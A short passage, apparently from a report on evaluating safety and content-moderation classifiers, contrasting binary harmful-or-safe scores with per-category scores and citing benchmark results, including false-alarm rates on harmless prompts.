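A classifier can also score well on the binary verdict but poorly on the categories. *HarmThoughts* (2026) is a benchmark of harmful behaviour in the reasoning that language models write before they answer. It tested existing detection methods on the same texts with its full set of sixteen labels, then with the labels merged into six groups, three groups and finally two. The methods performed better as the labels became coarser, and all of them did well on the binary version.

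Tan and colleagues found the same pattern in commercial and open moderation systems. Category scores for the seven systems they tested, including LionGuard 2, ranged from about 30% to 70%. Averaging over categories also hides differences between them. On rules taken from Instagram's policies, Kang and colleagues found an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation.

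Category scores also can't replace a score for the overall safe-or-harmful verdict. If a classifier labels every hateful text as violence and every violent text as hate, its F1 for both categories is zero, but it could still block all the right messages. And if the test set contains only harmful text, category scores can't show how often the classifier flags harmless text. da Cruz Filho and colleagues found that none of their five main benchmarks contained a harmless prompt, so they set aside 600 harmless prompts to measure false alarms. Their smallest generative model flagged 3.8% of these and Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 4.8%, a difference of about six prompts.
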